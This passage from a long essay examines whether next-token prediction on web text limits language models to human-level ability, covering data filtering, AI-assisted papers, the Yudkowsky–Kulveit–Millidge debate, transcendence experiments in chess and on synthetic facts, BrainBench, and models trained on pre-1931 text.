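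Mowshowitz replied that such tokens must be useful, since developers could easily remove them. He also saw no reason why memorising should hurt, and expected knowledge to be essential to thinking, especially unusual thinking.

The first half of that reply is weak, because developers already remove a great deal of the raw web before training. This also weakens Karpathy's complaint, since a typical page of the raw web is not typical of a modern training set. But he did have a concrete case of memory getting in the way. When he was writing nanochat, an unusual program, coding agents kept misreading it because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". Removing junk such as stock tickers would not have helped, because the typical way of writing a program is often a good one. The problem looks more like a pull towards whatever is common, which could matter in research,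 where the right approach to a new problem may be rare.

### How filtering works

A developer starts with a crawl of the web and extracts the main text from each page, leaving out menus and advertisements. Simple rules then remove some pages, such as those with hardly any complete sentences.

Deduplication removes copies. One method breaks each page into overlapping runs of a few words and compares the resulting sets $A$ and $B$:

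$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two pages share 90 runs of text out of 110 distinct runs in total, their similarity is 0.82, and the developer might keep only one. Comparing every pair of pages in full would take far too long, so a program compares short numerical fingerprints instead. A press release that appeared on 500 sites then counts once. This reduces the weight of systematic errors that spread by copying, but if 500 people make the same mistake in their own words, all 500 pages will remain.

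A quality classifier is a small model that scores pages. The developer trains it on examples of the text they want and of ordinary web text, then keeps the pages that score highest. Suppose 100 pages out of 1,000 are good, and the classifier passes 90% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones. It keeps 90 of each, so the share of good pages rises from 10% to 50%, while the corpus shrinks by 82%. A stricter threshold would raise the share of good pages further but keep fewer pages overall.

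Finally, the developer decides how much to draw from each source. If source $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the training tokens and the model's average loss on it is $L_k$, training minimises

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

Open-access papers might make up 0.4% of a very large crawl. Drawing 4% of the training tokens from them gives them ten times their original share of the training data, but also means repeating them more often.

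### Six years of better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such work has achieved. They took published model recipes (architectures with their training settings) and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations from different years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones, such as Ultra-FineWeb, draw on far more of the web and use much more sophisticated filters.

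They could not compare the models by loss, because each corpus would have given a different test. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and they repeated runs to reduce noise. They expressed progress as compute efficiency, so a 2x gain means reaching the same score with half the computation.

At the largest compute budget tested, 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOPs), better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better models gave a gain of 3.7x. Adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new corpus helped an old model recipe about as much as a recent one.

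By a common rule of thumb, that budget would train a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The 2019 corpus alone could supply that many tokens, so most of the 12-fold gain probably came from better text rather than more of it. This supports premise 2 as a description of the web, but also shows that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem.

The result may not carry over to large models. DeepSeek trained on roughly 2,500 times as many tokens. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity, so its developer has to choose the training text carefully, whereas a large model may be able to take in a lot of poor text and still learn from the useful part. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than a bigger corpus of lower average quality. On this view, Karpathy's complaint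 applies mainly to small models.

The comparison may also understate the value of the model recipes. Many improvements to them made larger training runs possible by preventing failures or saving memory, which are problems that don't arise in small runs.

The benchmarks are a more serious limitation, because multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of research ability. Some recent filters are trained to select whatever text improves a model's performance. If developers measure that performance with exam-style questions, the filter will select more text that resembles exams, and part of the 12-fold gain may come from this.

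Developers can probably still find better filters. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that an automated researcher could test changes to a corpus by training on each version and comparing the results. But they also observe that "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much".

### What a filter leaves in and throws away

Every filter relies on somebody's judgement or on a measurement that stands in for it. OpenWebText relied on Reddit users, who upvote what they like. A developer who gives journal articles extra weight relies on editors and reviewers, and inherits their preference for significant results. The melting-point error would also get through the filter, since a page with the wrong figure can be as well written as one with the right figure.

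Filtering text for truth is much harder than filtering it for good prose. The Center for Open Science reports that in SCORE, a programme that began in 2019, people predicted whether findings would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy by the best-performing measure. None of three automated methods predicted replication consistently. A current language model might do better, but a filter as accurate as those people would still misjudge nearly a quarter of the studies.

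Filtering can't restore what authors left out, and it may discard some of the reasoning they did record. For example, a classifier trained to give textbooks high scores may give a low score to a forum thread in which an expert tries two bad ideas before a good one, because the thread is untidy and full of false statements.

### Papers written with AI

The scholarly record has been changing since late 2022. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, Kobak and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many open-access biomedical papers use words typical of language models more often than human writing habits would explain. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports those estimates as 52% of papers in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. For passages of equal length, the rate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

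These figures cover everything from corrected grammar to whole ghostwritten sections, which the method can't tell apart. They also depend on a guess about how scientists would write today if language models did not exist. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the blogger telescoper (2026) makes this point about an estimate of more than half for recent astronomy papers. Estimates of text that AI wrote outright are lower. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) bases its estimate on a sample of nearly 12,000 papers.

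The number of papers is also growing. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works out better rules and tools. Because the limit applies to whoever submits the paper, telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time arXiv's volunteers have.

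A good filter may catch irrelevant text, such as a thin paper that says nothing new, but shared errors are a larger worry. When a thousand scientists write their own introductions, many of their misunderstandings differ, but if most of them ask the same few models for help, they may all repeat the same one. Dmitry Kobak raised this concern in an interview reported in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), warning that any bias in the models would spread through the whole literature. In the training data of a later base model, the shared error would look like agreement among a thousand independent authors.

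Mathematics has some protection against errors, because software can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, all without Lean code.

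## Whether a text predictor can know more than its authors

Web text leaves out much of how experts think and repeats some of their mistakes. Premise 3 of the plateau argument is that a model that learns to predict this text cannot reliably exceed what the text supports. The premise is attractive because people wrote the text, so a perfect imitation of it would seem to be about as clever as they are. Working out what training on prediction rewards helps to test this intuition.

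### What a perfect predictor would write

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that people write the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is the average of $-\log Q(x)$ over texts drawn from $P$. Adding and subtracting $\log P(x)$ inside the average splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\log P(x)]}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

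The first part, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable the text itself is. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Because $H(P)$ does not depend on the model, a model minimises its loss exactly when it minimises this divergence, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out.

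The entropy is the irreducible loss in Patel's essay. Nobody knows its exact value for English, because a model's measured loss gives only an upper bound, as *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains. A model's loss can fall below the entropy on its own training text if it memorises that text, but this doesn't help it predict new text. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) estimated the entropy token by token and found that models generalised better when training brought their loss close to the entropy but not below it.

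For example, if 80% of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney", the entropy of the next word is 0.50. A model that gives each city a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is better informed but has a higher loss, 0.93. The lowest possible loss is 0.50, for a model that reproduces the 80–20 split.

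Context can narrow the split. In an encyclopaedia the next word is almost certainly "Canberra", and a good predictor would identify the source as an encyclopaedia from the preceding paragraphs. A perfect predictor would complete a textbook's sums correctly, but it would include a weak pupil's usual mistakes when completing that pupil's homework. Given the methods section of a paper, it would predict the results as precisely as the evidence allowed, perhaps more precisely than the scientists could have before the experiment. Given a page explaining that a famous problem is still open, it would not continue with a solution.

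The formula also doesn't account for how much computation a prediction takes. If the earlier words determine the next one, its entropy is zero, even if a computer would need a thousand years to work it out. The best-known argument that text predictors are not limited to human ability relies on this.

### Yudkowsky's list of primes

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He then asks whether the difficulty of this task stops rising at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

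Yudkowsky's main example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. One line might be "8633, 89, 97". The author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. The predictor gets 8633 first and has to find its factors. If it tried the primes in order, it would reach 89 on the 24th try. The author can still multiply two primes of a hundred digits or more in a single multiplication, but no known method can practically factor the product once it is large enough.

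An imitator would have an easier time, since it can choose its own primes and multiply them to write any convincing line. But a predictor has to give a high probability to the line that somebody actually wrote. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the author.

The rest of the post extends this to ordinary text. A results section reports how an experiment turned out, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend hours writing passages that a model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes knowledge that the person making it lacks. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being equally prone to them.

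AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same general point, that continuing a text correctly can be much harder than writing it. Medical case reports are an example. The doctor has usually seen the biopsy result before starting to write. A model that reaches the words "the diagnosis was" has only the symptoms and test results on the page, so it predicts the next words better if it can diagnose the patient.

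The post ends with the stronger claim that the models' training task is harder than being an actual human, which Yudkowsky calls a "naked mathematical truth". He infers that the models would probably not end up thinking as humans do.

### Kulveit's reply

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text does not imply a cap at human intelligence, but thought Yudkowsky had argued for this badly. Kulveit's main objection, in a reply to Yudkowsky's post, was that brains also learn by predicting, in their case signals from the senses. Neuroscientists call this theory predictive coding, and Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel. Perfectly predicting what reaches a human eye would also require understanding nearly everything. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the collider that found the Higgs boson. To make sense of what was on the screen, the friend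 needed a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions.

Predicting text and functioning as a person are equally hard in the limit. Calling one harder is a "type error", in Kulveit's words, because a comparison needs a standard of performance as well as a task. GPT-4 would fail at functioning as a person, which people do well enough, but people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does. Neither fact shows which is more capable overall, just as storing a 50,000-digit number doesn't make a phone smarter than its owner.

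Kulveit also argued that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what its loss function rewards, since every real system has limited computing power and has to use it where it improves predictions most. People who want to predict lottery numbers still can't, and a model trying to predict someone's random slips would be in much the same position. The way to predict systematic errors with the least computing power may be to copy the process that produces them, which would make the actress more like her character than Yudkowsky suggests.

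Yudkowsky answered that he wrote the post for people who think imitating humans cannot teach a model anything humans can't do, not to compare the two tasks in the abstract. A later commenter stated the remaining claim more carefully, saying that the objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. Kulveit accepted this but still objected to the argument from task difficulty.

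The list of primes is enough to show that human text can reward more than human-level ability, so Yudkowsky seems right about the training target. But the list gives no reason to expect a trained model to pass human level in chemistry, so Kulveit seems right about the reasoning.

Another commenter illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a trained player that wins a third of its games has learned only to move at random. The difficulty of perfect play shows how much a player could improve, but it doesn't show how much training will improve it.

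### What the factoring example shows about learning

Factoring is a good test of the gap between reward and learning because a factor is much easier to check than to find. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number from 1991. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that anyone could confirm this with one division, while another engineer at Lu's company said that finding the number may have taken at least seven months. The previous record, a 250-digit number factored in 2020, took several months on tens of thousands of computers. The keys that protect internet traffic are more than twice as long as RSA-260.

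AI has since contributed to this kind of work by coordinating computing capacity, not by predicting the digits. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in this way in September to help factor a 270-digit number, without a new algorithm. Rumours that an AI lab had found a fast method circulated in November. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected them but said the labs may hold other undisclosed results in cryptography.

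Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, study programs that write one token at a time, using only the tokens already written. They credit Wu's earlier work with showing that no efficient program of this kind can write a random product followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. If factoring is as hard as most cryptographers believe, no amount of training can remove this limit, because it holds even for a program designed by someone who knows exactly what the text should look like.

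The limit disappears if the program can write in a different order. A program able to insert tokens anywhere can write the two primes first and then put their product in front of them. A model with a private scratchpad could do the same. But this helps only with writing a new line, because to predict a line somebody else wrote, the model would still have to factor the product.

Even if factoring were feasible, training on the web would hardly encourage it. A model that guesses the digits of a 130-digit factor at random has a total loss of about 300 on them. If one such line appeared in every ten billion tokens, perfect factoring would lower the average loss by 0.00000003. A developer would never notice, and the model's capacity would go to more common patterns.

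#### Hidden causes that a model can infer

Most of the unstated facts behind a text are easier to infer than the factors of a large number. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ran experiments at both ends of this range of difficulty. They start with Ilya Sutskever's example of a model reading a murder mystery up to the point where the detective names the killer. To predict the name, the model has to solve the case, whereas the author may have chosen the killer first and then invented the clues.

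In the harder experiment, the data came from a row of 32 cells, each on or off, which a simple rule updated four times. The researchers hid some of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the final row. With $h$ cells hidden, the lowest possible loss is $h$ bits, and the model reached it. But the computation this took grew exponentially with $h$, as one would expect if the model had learned to try every combination and discard those that didn't fit. The number of combinations rises from 1,024 with ten hidden cells to about a million with twenty.

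The easier experiment used sequences made from eight symbols. A program generated a sequence of 512 symbols using a table of the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. The researchers showed the model the sequence and only part of the table, so it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence. It learned to do so, and its final loss matched the best achievable by combining the visible entries with such estimates. The model had acquired a skill that was absent from the process that generated its data, since the program looked up every probability and never had to estimate one.

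This is a counterexample to the strong form of premise 3, although in a toy setting. Whether the premise holds for expert thinking depends on which of the two experiments such thinking resembles. Filling in the omitted steps of a proof is probably closer to the easy experiment, and guessing an unpublished laboratory trick is probably closer to the hard one.

### What all the text implies together

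In a 2022 essay describing language models as simulators, the pseudonymous writer janus made a broader case for prediction. On this view, a model learns something like the rules by which text unfolds, and can use them to play out situations that nobody has written about. Its ability is therefore limited by what the whole corpus implies about the world, not by the ability of the most capable author in it.

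To see how this could work, suppose a thousand sailors each log the depth of a harbour at a few places, and none of them has a chart. A model that memorises the logs has to guess when a sailor reports from somewhere new, but a model that has combined them into a chart can predict the depth there. The chart lowers the model's loss and contains more than any one sailor knew.

Scientific literature offers many similar opportunities because specialists seldom read far outside their fields. Pretraining rewards a model for connecting two fields whenever the connection helps it predict text from either one. This is a better reason for optimism than the list of primes, because ordinary computation can easily turn many soundings into a chart.

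janus allowed that getting such knowledge out of a model might not be easy, and gave two ways in which prediction could fall short of general intelligence. Some of the necessary predictions might be too hard for a model to learn, as with factoring. Or the text might hold too little information to make them at all, as it would if the sailors had never visited half of the harbour.

### Millidge's case against

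In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a better model is one that matches the distribution of web text more closely. Because that distribution contains no superintelligent behaviour, he concluded that even a model that matched it perfectly would not behave like a superintelligence.

Given the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, an accurate text predictor would continue with somebody's opinion or a remark about how hard the problem is, even if it could somehow work out the answer. Millidge makes this argument in reply to some enthusiasts for scaling, who had hoped that a strong enough predictor would give the solution. Nobody has solved alignment, and the web is full of people saying so. A good model of the web has learned this, so it would treat the solution as an unlikely continuation.

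Cleverer prompts have the same problem. Someone could write that the year is 2050 and that what follows comes from a textbook on how researchers solved alignment, but on today's web such a passage would most likely come from a discussion about prompting or from a crank. A better predictor will detect this more readily. Millidge thinks instruction tuning doesn't obviously help either, because it teaches the model to predict what a helpful answerer would say, and that answerer doesn't have the solution.

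Millidge suggests that a model might generalise beyond its data partway through training, then lose the extra ability as it fits the data more closely. Children learning English often go through a similar stage, when they apply a rule too widely and say "goed" before learning that people say "went". Millidge's idea is speculative, because nobody has shown this happening with research ability, but nothing in the loss formula would protect an ability that made predictions worse.

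A related complaint is that predicting everything is wasteful. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives the example of chess, where a model trained on all recorded games has to learn how weak players lose as well as how strong ones win. The records take up several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish, including its rules for judging positions, fits in three or four megabytes. This is a reasonable worry about efficiency, but it doesn't establish a limit on ability, because a model that knows how bad players lose can also know how good ones win.

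#### Does the target decide so much?

Millidge's description of the target is correct, but for most interesting prompts it doesn't determine what the model should write. Nearly every long passage appears on the web at most once. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that a model is trained only on the continuations people happened to write, not on the full range of possible ones. A new prompt has no recorded frequencies of continuations for the model to match, so its output depends on how it generalises.

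The alignment prompt is also unusually unfavourable because it names a famous problem that everyone knows is unsolved. An obscure lemma followed by the word "Proof" is a better prompt, since such text usually continues with a valid proof. If nobody has proved the lemma, a good predictor may be unable to tell, and its best continuation is still a valid proof if it can find one. Training on thousands of other lemmas has rewarded the ability to find such proofs. This kind of prompt avoids the difficulty for small unsolved problems, but it doesn't give the predictor the ability to solve them.

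### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

A model may also have learned something that its usual answers don't reveal. Training rewards a model for tracking what is true even when the text it has to predict is false. A page claiming that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

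Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a miniature version of this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). Each training example paired two subjects with two facts about them, either both right or both random. When the two kinds of example are equally common, a model that can identify the kind from the first fact can reduce its prediction loss on the second by up to one bit. If 99% of examples are true, the maximum reduction falls to 0.08 bits. Small models first memorised the facts and then, over a longer period, developed an internal signal that separated true examples from false ones. The researchers found related behaviour in full-sized pretrained models, where false statements earlier in a prompt made later predictions less accurate.

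The Sydney problem is less serious than it looks, because a model can give "Sydney" a substantial probability on a careless web page and still represent internally that the capital is Canberra. Earlier studies that Ravfogel and colleagues cite got models to answer more truthfully by adjusting this internal representation directly.

"True" in these experiments means little more than agreeing with most of the training data. If 600 pages copy a wrong melting point from the same handbook, the signal will mark the wrong figure as true. Researchers can use the signal to recover what the corpus mostly gets right, but not to answer unsolved problems, because those have no majority answer.

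Millidge grants that models probably contain a number of discoveries that could be made by combining their sources. He doubts that these would be easy to extract, because a prompt that reliably produced one might have to include almost enough information to derive it.

That is the worst case, and selecting the correct solution could take far fewer bits. If a model gives that solution a probability of one in a million, selecting it takes about 20 bits, while a written proof may contain thousands. The model would have supplied nearly all the information. As with any repeated sampling, something still has to identify the correct answer. If the probability is one in $10^{100}$, no practical amount of sampling will find the answer, and saying that the model "has" the ability would be meaningless.

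One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked where a model's ability comes from and suggested comparing two ways of using it to forecast a news event. The model could be asked for the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method works better, much of the model's useful thinking is copied from people. Its ability would then depend heavily on how much of their reasoning people have written down, so premise 1 would matter again. The commenter expected each method to be better in some respects, since a model also picks up patterns in the news that no human reasoner has noticed.

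### Different minds behind the same text

Millidge's other main argument, which doesn't depend on prompts, is that many different accounts of what authors were thinking can fit the same text, a problem known as underdetermination. For example, a paper might report that a chemist ran a reaction at 60 degrees. Perhaps the chemist tried five temperatures and 60 worked best, or 60 was the first one tried, or the heater went no higher.

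Bayes' rule shows why more text of the same kind wouldn't help. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ about the author, the odds after reading a text $x$ are

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid x)}{P(h_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(x \mid h_1)}{P(x \mid h_2)}$$

If both hypotheses make the text equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a million such papers. The loss doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either, because a model that assumes the wrong one predicts these papers as well as a model that assumes the right one.

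Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, describe a language model's situation with a variation on Plato's cave. People in the cave see only shadows of the real world. The model is in a second cave, further back, and can only hear those people talk about the shadows. A scientist who can't decide between two explanations can run an experiment to distinguish between them, but during pretraining a model has only the experiments that people chose to run and report.

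A model can be good at chemistry without knowing why one chemist chose 60 degrees, just as a student can. Getting the reason wrong matters only if the competing accounts would lead to different decisions in new research. Many gaps also close when the text is varied enough, since a thesis from the same laboratory may list all five temperatures.

In the remaining cases, two explanations fit everything published so far but imply different next steps. Such cases are common at the edge of a field, almost by definition, because researchers would already have settled any question the literature could settle. Even a perfect predictor would be uncertain in these cases, but it could identify which explanations were still open, and a model that could run experiments would be well placed to choose between them.

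Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. The training objective doesn't limit a model to human level, and a model can learn things that none of the people who wrote its training text knew, as the model in Finzi and colleagues' easier experiment did. But the objective doesn't guarantee that a model will exceed human level in any given field. That happens only if the text contains enough clues, the model learns to use them with the compute available, and somebody can get the result out of the model.

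## Experiments on models that exceed their training data

Chess is convenient for testing premise 3 because players have ratings and record their moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models only on games between weak players. Two of the three played much better than any player in their training data.

They define transcendence as beating the best source, not just the average one:

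$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the trained model, $f_i$ is the $i$-th person whose games or writing it learned from, and $R$ is the average score on some test. A model can outperform its sources by averaging out their mistakes, by following whichever source knows the subject, or by combining facts that no single source had all of.

### Averaging out mistakes

In a hypothetical game decided by five positions, 70% of weak players find the right move in each position. A typical player gets all five right 17% of the time ($0.7^5$), and so does a model that copies the players faithfully, including their mistakes. A model that always plays the most common move gets all five right every time, although no player in its data is nearly that reliable.

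If one of the five positions instead contains a trap that 70% of the players fall for, a typical player gets all five right about 7% of the time ($0.7^4 \times 0.3$). The model that always plays the most common move never gets all five right, because it falls for the trap in every game. Averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the sources share, as with the melting point copied from one handbook.

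The right move can be the most common one even when most players make mistakes, as long as their mistakes are scattered. If 40% of players find the right move and the rest divide evenly among six different blunders, the right move is four times as common as any blunder.

A setting called the sampling temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest option. It changes the probability of each option $y$ to

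$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model gives the right move a probability of 70% and a single blunder 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the right move to 84%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 99.98%. Zhang and colleagues proved that, at temperature 1, a perfect copy can't beat its best source if every source is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. The copy's score is then the mean of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

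The chess models had 50 million parameters each and learned from Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. They saw only the moves and the result of each game, never the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper also gives a figure nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000. By the usual rating formula, a 1500-rated player is expected to score about 95% of the points against a 1000-rated one.

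Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and then lose the game with one bad move.

The model capped at 1500 did not show this effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data weren't varied enough, and the players in that dataset did choose from a narrower range of moves in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. If so, players rated 1500 mostly lack the same knowledge, and averaging their moves can't supply it.

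Lowering the temperature requires no further training and no answer key, so this counts as exceeding the data by pretraining alone, even on the prompting-only reading. But research is probably more like the 1500 case. A model could remove many of scientists' careless mistakes because these differ from one scientist to another, but most members of a field tend to share its wrong assumptions. The researchers warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert can't.

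### Following the right author

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the chess work to sources with different specialities. Suppose a chemist answers 90% of chemistry questions correctly and 30% of law questions, while a lawyer does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test that is half chemistry and half law. If the chemist writes 80% of the text about chemistry and the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law, then 78% of the written answers are right, and a model that imitates the text scores 78%, even without a low temperature. If both people write equally about both subjects, the model scores 60%.

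For two authors $a$ and $b$, a model of this kind can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well author $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote a given text on that question. In other words, people have to write more about the subjects they know better. In the example, both differences are 0.6 on chemistry questions and −0.6 on law questions, so the average is 0.36.

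To try this on a real model, Abreu and colleagues invented a network of facts about fictional people, places and other things, which the model could not have seen before. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and simulated experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the whole. They then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. When there were enough experts and each kept mostly to what they knew, GPT-2 answered almost every question correctly. Averaging also worked well in this artificial setting. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, GPT-2 got over 80% right at temperature 0.

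Much of a chatbot's range of knowledge comes from combining what different authors know. A model that knows as much chemistry as a chemist and as much law as a lawyer outperforms both of them overall, so it meets the definition of transcendence, but the chemist would learn no chemistry from it. This method can't solve an unsolved problem, because at least one author must already have the right answer.

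A shared misconception can also appear more often in the training data than the experts' correct answer. If one person in 100 is an expert and the other 99 all repeat the same mistake, the right answer is the most common only if the expert writes more than 99 times as much on the subject as each of the others. Experts seem likely to write that much more about protein chemistry, but much less likely to do so about diet.

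### Joining facts that no one person knew

Combining facts from different people matters more for research, but it was much harder. For example, one simulated expert might know where a person was born and another might know who founded that town, but neither alone could say who founded the person's birthplace.

Abreu and colleagues used a newer model for this test, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. It learned nearly all the individual facts. To teach it the format, they also trained it on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could have known. On two-step questions that needed facts from two different experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised the score to over 60%.

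So the model usually had both facts but failed to combine them unless it could write out the steps. More pretraining may not fix this. The paper cites two earlier studies of the problem. One found that the gap did not shrink in larger models, and the other found that larger models got better at recalling the first fact but not the second. Writing out the steps looks more promising, and models now do it routinely, though mostly after extensive post-training.

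The question also told the model which facts to connect. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them pointless, and part of a scientist's skill is noticing which facts belong together. The harbour example from the previous section didn't require this skill, because every sounding was about the same harbour. Abreu and colleagues leave a further possibility, which they call skill discovery, to future work.

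### Predicting neuroscience results

*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) tested models on real findings that were newer than the training text. The test, BrainBench, has 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second, coherent version of each with a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract, and a model's pick is the version on which it has the lower loss.

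A group of 171 human experts had scored 63.4%, and large language models had scored higher. Luo, Sun and Love wanted to know whether beating the experts took broad training and reasoning or just familiarity with the literature. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers and abstracts from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63%, but only with a set of tokens derived from neuroscience text, which kept technical terms whole. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2, further trained on the same papers, scored 63.5%. A GPT-2 with 774 million parameters beat the experts, and the best large models scored about 15 points higher than the 124-million-parameter model.

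With only 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 63% is about 7 points either way. The small model is clearly better than guessing, which would give 50%, but the test is too small to show precisely how it compares with the experts.

Such a small model seems unlikely to have reasoned its way to these answers, but it had trained on far more of the literature than any neuroscientist has read. Reading 1.3 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take a person more than 30 years of full-time work. The result is good evidence that a field's papers together contain information that its researchers haven't extracted, and that next-token prediction can extract some of it.

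Some of that information may be about which results get published rather than how the brain works. The answer key consists of the published results, so a model that has learned what tends to get published would do well whether or not the results replicate. The false versions might also have slightly unnatural wording, which a language model would be good at detecting.

Predicting a result also comes very late in the research process, after somebody has chosen the question, designed the experiment and decided what to measure. BrainBench also supplies two possible outcomes, one of which is known to be the published one, so the test taker never has to think of an outcome that nobody expected. When two outcomes are equally likely, a forecast with 63% accuracy provides about 0.05 bits of information, while a decisive experiment would provide a full bit. Such a forecaster could help a laboratory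 decide which experiments to run first, but the laboratory would still have to run them.

### Models trained only on old text

When a modern model explains a past discovery, it may be recalling the answer from its training data rather than working it out. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) points out that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of what came later, just as a historian writing about 1938 can't forget the war that followed. The alternative is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

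Several such models now exist. Göttlich and colleagues built the Ranke-4B family to study what people in the past believed, not to look for discoveries. Its models have 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest model in the table below, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other models, including Michael Hla's GPT-1900 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

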